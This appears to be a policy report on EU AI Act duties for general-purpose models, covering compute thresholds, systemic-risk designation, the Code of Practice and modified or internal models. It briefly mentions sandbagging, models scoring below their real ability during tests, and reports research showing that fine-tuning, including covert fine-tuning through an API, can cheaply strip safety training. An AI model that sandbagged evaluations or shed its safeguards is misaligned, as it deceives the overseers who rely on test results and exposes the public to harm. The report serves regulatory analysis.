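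The formula applies to models that use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of them, and for these the calculation should include only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the upper threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold.

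A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the European Commission's reference models took 370,000 chip-hours on chips that can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved half that speed, the total is roughly 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the result is accurate within 30 percent. A provider that reports more than about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have crossed the upper threshold without knowing it.

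### The presumption of systemic risk

A general-purpose model belongs to the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, keeps this figure. In early 2025 the European Commission estimated that training at this scale cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were doing it.

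For the upper threshold, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used outside the main training run. If a company has a model write 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments that only taught its staff something, and the training of separate models that grade the main model's answers. Later training by the same provider counts toward the same model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, usually when it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

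According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Because companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the notification is due then, possibly months before there is a model to test. The notification must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's development.

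A provider can contest the presumption in its notification, but it must show that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, usually because the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission expects benchmark results as evidence, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details of the model's design and data. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because the safety duties already require safeguards. Those duties apply until the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted its arguments. If the facts then change substantially, the provider must notify again.

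The Commission does not regard "the most advanced models" as a fixed level, so the standard that a provider has to argue against changes over time. This matters more as the training compute of leading models rises further above the threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP when he objected to an American proposal that uses the same cutoff. If that is right, a new model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the European threshold with about 3 percent of the leaders' compute, and its provider has a reasonable case that it lacks high-impact capabilities.

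A model that stronger competitors have overtaken could still be at least as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2023. If it can help somebody make a pathogen, that danger remains. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, but several of the risks in Recital 110 depend on what a model can do in absolute terms. The relative definition keeps the stricter tier small, but it also allows models with a dangerous ability to leave the tier once that ability has become common, which may be when the most people have access to it.

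The exact number of models now in the stricter tier is hard to determine. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers, and there must be many more now. The number of companies has probably grown more slowly. According to Clifford Chance, the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary document on meeting the model-level duties, was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

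### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also place a model in the stricter tier by its own decision, whatever the model's training compute. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking account of seven criteria in Annex XIII. As artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces them, these are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
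- the training compute, or substitutes such as the cost or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, for example biological sequences
- results of benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end-users

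The annex assigns no weights to its criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion. It could designate a moderately capable model because of its enormous number of users, or a little-used model because of an unusual ability. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

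The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published by the European Commission on 25 November 2026, describes discussions about the panel's first work on evaluations, cyber risk, biological and chemical dangers, and loss of control. It mentions no qualified alert or designation, so this route remains largely untested.

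### A biological model that the definition seems to miss

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose AI models, so the Commission can't designate any other model, however dangerous it may be. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that the Commission seems unable to designate for this reason.

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This can help develop vaccines and treatments. To see whether ESM3 could also help an attacker, researchers divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing an agent, building it, learning from tests of it and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge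 that these ratings are subjective and that they measured nothing in a laboratory. Other researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

The Act's wording could cover ESM3. Its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the one billion in Recital 98, and the family can perform several different tasks with proteins. But the Commission's guidelines suggest that it is not covered, because it generates protein sequences and structures rather than human language, images or video, and resembles the models of physical systems that the guidelines give as examples outside the definition. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. This is odd, because Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output that can support designation. A biological model can fall outside the definition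 and so never be assessed under a criterion that seems to have been written for such models.

The paper's compute figure for the smallest version of the model needs correcting. The researchers give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the lower threshold of 10²³. But they also report 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, and multiplying 6 × parameters × tokens gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The higher figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, far better. To reach the lower threshold, the developer would have had to train the small model on the same data about fifteen times. Anybody can download the small version, while the larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters. The version that most worries the researchers therefore seems to fail the Commission's criterion on compute as well as the one on language.

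Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission revise its guidelines, for instance by dropping the language requirement. Revising them would need no new legislation, but dropping that requirement alone would bring in only the largest version of ESM3. They also suggest that the Commission interpret "generality" broadly enough to include a model with many uses in one field, and then designate ESM3 directly. The guidelines permit exceptions below 10²³ FLOP, so the Commission could designate the small version too. But the same interpretation might cover a weather model that produces many kinds of forecast, which would revive one of Stability AI's complaints about Parliament's 2023 text.

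A third proposal is to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII even if it is not general-purpose. This would take longer, but it fits the problem best, because the concern about ESM3 is its capability in biology, not its generality. The researchers finally suggest export controls on biological models, which would address transfers across the EU's borders but not misuse within them.

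### Why legislators chose compute

On the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the legislators reason that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and that training compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the Act entered into force. Larger models trained on more data had generally performed better on a wide range of tasks. The legislators also acknowledge that people may discover the full range of a model's abilities only after its release.

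Compute has practical advantages over a direct measurement of ability. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. It is a single number that small and large companies can calculate in the same way. It is fairly hard to disguise, because a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP occupies thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months and shows up in purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use. Test scores are easier to influence, because a developer that wanted to stay out of the stricter tier could choose tests on which its model scores poorly, or train the model to score poorly.

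Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend this approach most fully in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They would use compute as a first filter, to identify models that deserve notification and closer examination while placing little burden on everybody else. They consider it an imperfect proxy for risk and do not think regulators should use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The 10²⁵ threshold partly fits this advice, since a provider can contest it. But it is more than a filter, because crossing it brings the full safety duties unless and until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments.

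### How the proxy weakens

The most general problem is that developers learn to train models more efficiently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold reduction each year. If the reduction were exactly threefold, an ability that first required 10²⁵ FLOP would require 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³, after three years. After a little more than four years, it would require 10²³, the threshold for a model to count as general-purpose.

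The estimate is uncertain. Its range for each halving is 5 to 14 months, which puts the compute needed after three years between about 7 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴. It is also based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for more specific abilities may fall at a different rate. But even at the slowest rate in the range, the compute needed for the same ability falls far below the upper threshold within three years. A fixed threshold therefore misses more and more models with the abilities it originally covered, even as growing training budgets push more models above it.

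Distillation lowers the compute count more abruptly. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent", and the student acquires some of the parent's abilities with a fraction of the compute. The European Commission lets the student's provider leave out the compute used to train the parent, but the provider must count the compute used to generate the training examples unless those examples are publicly accessible.

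Suppose the parent is the model with 405 billion parameters, and it generates a trillion tokens to train a student with 8 billion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the parent uses 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the student takes another 4.8 × 10²². The student's total is about 8.6 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the upper threshold, although training the parent took 3.8 × 10²⁵. Even if the developer kept only one token in ten and had to count the compute used to generate the rest, the total would be 8.1 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. For the lower threshold, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. The student's 4.8 × 10²² is below that threshold too, so it would be general-purpose only under the exception for unusually general models.

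The gap may be smaller where one company trains both the parent model and the student. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. It could therefore argue that the student is a version of the parent, but not when a competitor trains the student.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Most of this compute counts toward the total, but training aimed at one skill, such as finding flaws in software, can improve that skill far more than the extra compute would suggest. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used 5 × 10²³ FLOP for such training, its total would rise only from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 6.8 × 10²⁴, which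 would not alert a regulator even if the model had become very good at breaking into computers.

Finally, the threshold does not count computation at the time of use, which can also make a model more capable. A model can reason at length before it answers, or several copies can work on a problem and compare results, so its ability depends partly on how much the customer is willing to spend. The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a thousand tokens and a thousand times as much to write a million, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

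Toby Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in the computation used to run models for customers could derail regulation based on training compute. Developers also run models to help train better ones, and he finds the effects of this harder to predict. The European rules handle this internal use better, because a provider must count the compute its models use to generate private training data. The rules can address computation for customers only through designation, where the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tools.

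### Capability tests and numbers of users

If compute is becoming less informative, the obvious alternative is to test what models can do. The Act already does this in a sense, since its legal condition is high-impact capabilities and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. Tests would catch an efficient or distilled model that the compute threshold misses. They could also target specific capabilities, so that a model with dangerous knowledge of virology would qualify for that reason even if it wrote poor software.

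But a test can't classify a model that does not exist yet, except through a forecast. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, which tools they provide and how long they let the model work, so a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that nobody found the right way to bring it out. Small developers would also have to run the tests to learn whether the rules applied to them, whereas they can estimate training compute in a minute by calculating 6 × N × D. For most models, tests therefore work better as a second step than as a first. Biological models like ESM3 are an exception, because their training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

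The number of users measures a model's reach. Reach is a sensible criterion for flaws such as the hiring biases that Bone and colleagues found, which do more damage when more employers rely on the same model, but it has little to do with whether one person could use a model to design a weapon. A company can count its users only after release, and it may have no count at all for an open model that people download and run themselves. The threshold of 10,000 registered business users in Annex XIII would therefore tend to catch popular commercial services and miss widely copied open models.

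The Commission has looked into these alternatives. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its Joint Research Centre worked with a pool of experts on ways to classify models (European Commission, 2025). One of the six resulting reports covers compute thresholds. The series also covers safety benchmarks and a model's reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). In its guidelines, which drew on this work, the Commission still calls compute the most suitable approach at present for identifying general-purpose models, but leaves open a later move to benchmarks.

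Sara Hooker (2024), a computer scientist who then led research at the AI company Cohere, is much more critical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, partly because small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. She expects fixed thresholds to fail and would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk. Her criticism is persuasive against any claim that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP. It is less damaging to Heim and Koessler's narrower claim, because a first filter can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, as long as somebody corrects them.

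The Act corrects mistakes much better when the compute threshold covers a model that is not especially capable than when it misses one that is highly capable. The provider has a strong incentive to point out only the first kind of mistake, and must supply the evidence for it. Under the European Commission's reading, a model enters the stricter tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, even below 10²⁵ FLOP. But until the Commission adopts further criteria, providers must notify it only when a model meets the compute threshold or a related one for modified models. The provider of an efficient and very capable model could therefore have all the safety duties without having to tell the Commission that the model exists.

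## What model providers must do

Article 53 of the AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. In the European Commission's edition, the provider must:

- write technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and supply it to the authorities on request
- give firms that build systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties
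- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining
- publish a summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers

Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier are exempt from the first two duties. None of the four duties sets a standard for how well or how safely a model behaves. If the model in the recruitment example disfavors older applicants, its provider can satisfy Article 53 by describing the problem accurately, without correcting it.

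The Code of Practice explains how to carry out these duties in two short chapters, on transparency and copyright, which Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) summarize in *Global AI Governance Overview*. A provider must fill in a standard form about its model, keep every version of the form for ten years after the model's release, and answer requests from downstream firms within 14 days. When it collects training data from the web, it must respect robots.txt files, which list the pages that automated visitors should not access, and must not get around technical barriers. It must also give copyright holders a contact for complaints. Kyrychenko et al. point out that nobody monitors copyright compliance as it happens, so enforcement depends on complaints after the event. A photographer would first have to suspect that a provider had used her pictures, and the public summary may not be detailed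 enough to confirm it.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The article doesn't define how much mitigation is enough or how soon a report is due. The Code's third chapter, on safety and security, deals with these questions in about forty pages.

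### What a provider gains by signing

Providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) is available. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply on the points it covers, but following the Code creates no such presumption. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory could therefore, in principle, follow every measure and still be in breach of the Act.

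The benefit of signing the Code is mostly practical. The European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. Other providers must report their own measures and explain why these are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. In practice, the Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that refuse to sign, although the Commission maintains that it imposes no obligations. Signatories can withdraw at any time or opt out of a chapter, but they then lose the benefit for that part. Until August 2026, the Commission also treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

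Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The list did not include Meta, which had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

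### One model under the safety chapter

Suppose the model company in the recruitment example has signed the Code. It plans to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, notifies the Commission on 1 March and intends to release the model on 1 October.

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. It must approve the framework by 29 March, four weeks after the notification, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the company sets out when it will run quick tests during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and who is responsible for what. It also estimates when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. Participants at a meeting of signatories considered combining such estimates into an industry-wide forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice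 meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The Code sets a procedure and deadlines for the framework, but the company decides most of the content.

The company has less freedom over which risks to consider. Every signatory must assess four: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Recital 110 also lists the first three. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, but for these the Code specifies only how to search. Discrimination is one of the examples to consider. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Bone and colleagues found hiring bias in fairly small ones. The company could reasonably conclude that age bias in recruitment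 is not a systemic risk. The safety chapter would then not require it to reduce the bias, whereas Parliament's 2023 text would have.

For each of the four listed risks, the company defines "risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company explains which tiers it would accept and with which safeguards, and adds a safety margin for testing errors and failed safeguards. The Code lets the company choose the tiers, the limit on acceptable risk and the size of the margin.

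For example, the company might test how well its model solves problems that come up in a virology laboratory, and decide that a score of 60 percent would be unacceptable without stronger safeguards. With a safety margin of 10 points, it would require those safeguards at 50 percent, so it could release a model that scores 47 percent without them. A competitor with the same test and limit but a margin of 15 points would require them at 45 percent, so it could not release an identical model without adding them. Both companies can comply with the Code if they justify their choices.

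A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks exceed the limit, it must take steps such as delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code describes the evaluations behind this decision in detail. Testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about, which can mean giving it tools or training it further. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluations must be "state of the art", a standard that rises as testing methods improve. These rules set a procedure, but no particular result counts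 as a pass.

Independent outside evaluators must test the model as well. A company that cannot find qualified evaluators, despite searching early, may proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. In a survey of experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62 to 87 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would reduce systemic risk. The survey did not measure the effect of actual audits. The Code gives outside evaluators no veto, and the company only has to report whether and how their findings influenced its decision.

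A company can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as references without the full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. The exception mainly helps companies with weaker models in the stricter tier, such as those trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

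The cybersecurity rules come closer to fixing a level of protection. The company chooses which attackers to defend against, but these must include insiders and an outside group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code lists specific measures, such as encrypting the model's parameters, and allows substitutes that achieve the same objective. A model is exempt from these rules if anyone can already download a more capable one.

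The Code requires the company to send the AI Office a Model Report by 1 October. The report must include the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from the outside evaluators, the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter report on time and the full one up to 15 business days later. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office has the full evidence. The company must generally update the report at least every six months while the model remains among its most capable.

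After release, the company must monitor the model and report serious incidents. The Code sets fixed deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
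| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply when the company has good reason to suspect that its model caused the incident. If the recruitment tool led an employer to break EU discrimination law, the model company might have to report this within 15 days, even if it had not treated hiring bias as a systemic risk. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

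### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The company that wants to sell a model also decides how dangerous the model is allowed to be. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents outside evaluation as a response to the concern that companies are "grading their own homework". Outside evaluation is only a partial answer, because evaluators can show that the company misjudged the model's risk, but the company has already set the limit for acceptable risk. It can also change that limit in a later version of its framework, as long as it records how and why.

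Signatories have discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The reasoning behind them can be sound in a single case, because a second source of dangerous help adds less risk than the first. But if every company reasons this way, the least cautious one determines how much risk they all accept.

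Defenders of the Code can reply that no regulator yet knows the right limits. To set one for the virology test, the AI Office would need to know how much a model with a given score increases the chance of an attack, and nobody has good data on this. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". A fixed limit could also become useless within months if all new models passed the test. And if the AI Office chose a limit that was too lenient, every company could adopt it, whereas if companies set their own limits, the AI Office can at least compare them.

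This is a good argument against writing exact scores into the Code, but not against setting any minimum. The drafters did not know which thieves would try to steal a model, yet they described an attacker with a budget of €1 million and required companies to defend against such an attacker. They could have written a similarly rough minimum for biological risk. For instance, the Code could bar companies from releasing a model if it enabled people without scientific training to complete the main steps of making a weapon in a controlled trial with harmless materials. Companies could still set stricter limits.

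Article 55 applies whatever the company's framework says, so the company's judgment is not legally final. The AI Office can read the justification in the Model Report and conclude that the limit is too lenient. But to defend that conclusion, it would need some idea of a better limit, and it would face the same lack of data as the company.

### Evidence of compliance

Most research on compliance concerns documentation, which outsiders can examine more easily than safety work. An early example is *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), in which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford graded ten providers against twelve requirements drawn from Parliament's draft, with up to four points for each. The best provider scored 36 out of 48, and three scored below 12. The draft was not yet law, so these grades measured how much providers would have had to change to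 comply.

Stanford researchers also publish a broader index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of transparency. In the latest edition, thirteen companies averaged 40 points, with groups at around 75, 35 and 15, according to Stanford University (2025). IBM scored highest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the average was 58 the year before and that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. But the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added four companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so the two averages are not directly comparable.

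*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models after release. Article 53 requires a public summary of training content, but a low score on the index is weak evidence of a breach, because most of the information the article requires goes to the AI Office and downstream firms rather than the public. The index also appeared in December 2025, eight months before the Commission could impose fines.

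A more recent study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), searched more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for references to the Act. The pages described public models, datasets and applications created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. Two people classified the matches by hand. Only 1,394 pages, or 0.033 percent, referred to the Act. About 81 percent of these made a claim about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two. The claims were mostly about who was responsible for complying, rather than how anyone had complied. One developer denied that a model was general-purpose because its training compute was below 10²³ FLOP, mistaking the Commission's indicative figure for a threshold in the Act.

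The tiny percentage is weak evidence of how many providers comply, because most of the pages describe datasets, applications or narrow models to which Article 53 does not apply, and a provider can meet its duties without mentioning the Act on Hugging Face. A more informative study would check only the general-purpose models released since August 2025 for a training summary and a copyright policy. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did find one clear reaction to the law in the platform's discussions. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, said they had retired them partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements.

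There is much less evidence about the safety duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared companies' practices with the Code's measures and found no public safety framework for three companies. Those companies may still have had frameworks, because the Code requires a signatory to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The full frameworks and Model Reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders usually cannot check where a company has set its limits or whether it has kept to them.

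## Where a provider's duties begin and end: modified, internal and open-weight models

The duties in Chapter V apply to the provider that placed a model on the EU market. In the recruitment example, the provider is clearly the model company. It is harder to say who has which duties when another firm retrains the model, when the developer uses it only in-house, when anyone can download it, or when the danger comes from the software built around it.

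### Modified models

Suppose the software firm downloads an open model and trains it further on past hiring decisions before building its tool. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act doesn't specify when this makes the firm a provider. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the firm becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indicator of such a change if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

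For the model with 405 billion parameters, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To cross it, the software firm would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the amount in its original training text. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on those 100 million tokens takes about 50 times as much compute with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion, so a fixed threshold would treat the two modifiers differently. But the relative threshold has an odd result for large models. If a company trained a new general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model would be presumed under the Act to have high-impact capabilities. If the company used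 the same compute to modify the 405-billion-parameter model, it would fall below the relative threshold and normally have no provider duties.

Many modifiers can't calculate the threshold, because developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can neither find nor estimate the figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

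| Original training compute (FLOP) | One third | Fallback value |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The fallback is lower than the true value in all three rows, and by a factor of 100 in the last. Customers therefore face a stricter rule when a developer keeps the true value secret.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. But if the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should anticipate the effects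 of smaller ones.

Those smaller modifications can make a model less safe or more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research showing that fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact. In one experiment, researchers covertly did this to GPT-4 through OpenAI's own API. In another, fine-tuning on harmless and commonly used data accidentally weakened safeguards. The paper also cites a study in which most of the techniques for improving a model's abilities raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

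The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that a modification that used less compute had changed a model's risk significantly, and firms would have difficulty predicting that decision. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* that the Commission's research arm has published proposals for behavioral tests of whether a changed model counts as new. Such tests would fit the legal criterion better than compute does, but someone would have to run them on each modified model.

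Williams and colleagues compare several ways to close the gap. Regulators could put duties directly on downstream developers, and so act against the firm that created the danger. But there are very many such firms, and most have few resources. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

Regulators could instead require the original developer to guard against risky modifications, for example by restricting fine-tuning or monitoring customers. The rules would then apply to fewer companies, but many of these measures don't work for open models, and developers might respond by forbidding useful modifications too. A developer could also evade a ban on training with dangerous data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. Ordinary liability law could cover harms that no rule anticipated, but victims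 would struggle to prove that a modification had caused their injury.

For now, the researchers recommend voluntary guidance and duties on original developers. They would add duties for downstream developers if evidence accumulates that modified models cause harm. They have found few verifiable cases so far, perhaps because harm is hard to trace to a modification.

If legislators do regulate downstream developers, Williams and colleagues suggest starting with those that modify an already regulated model and knowingly weaken its safeguards. The first rules would also cover developers that have reason to believe their changes raised the risk to an unacceptable level, for instance because the original developer warned them or the model became much better at tasks in a dangerous field. Both groups would have to register and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have reduced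 it.

This test is better aimed than the one-third rule, because it would cover a firm that spends a few hundred euros removing safeguards from a powerful model and then sells the result. It would do little about criminals, who won't register, or about firms that weaken safeguards without noticing. To help those firms, the original developer could test how common kinds of fine-tuning affect its model's safeguards and tell customers the results.

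### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Recital 97, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, deals with this in several sentences that are hard to reconcile:

- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
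- The duties do not apply to a company's own model in "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
- Systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.
- The definition of a general-purpose model does not cover models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market.

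The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its internal use affects people's rights in the EU or is essential for providing a product or service to others. A company that uses its own unreleased model to summarize staff meetings can therefore probably rely on the exclusion for internal processes, but it can't if it uses the model to rank its job applicants, because this affects their rights. The exclusion is harder to apply when the model writes code or training data for the next model the company will sell. Whether this work is essential to the new product may depend on how much of it the model does.

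The sentence about systemic-risk models comes soon after the exclusion and mentions their potentially serious effects. It could mean that the exclusion doesn't apply to them, or "relevant obligations" could mean only the duties that would apply anyway. The first reading is more natural, because the second would make the sentence redundant. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and can't create a duty that the articles lack.

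Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore bases his argument mainly on the Act's articles. His *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) examines the case for and against covering internal use. According to Apollo Research's summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Article 2(1) can be read to cover a developer that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, EU-based staff who use an internal system, and a foreign developer whose system produces output that people use in the EU.

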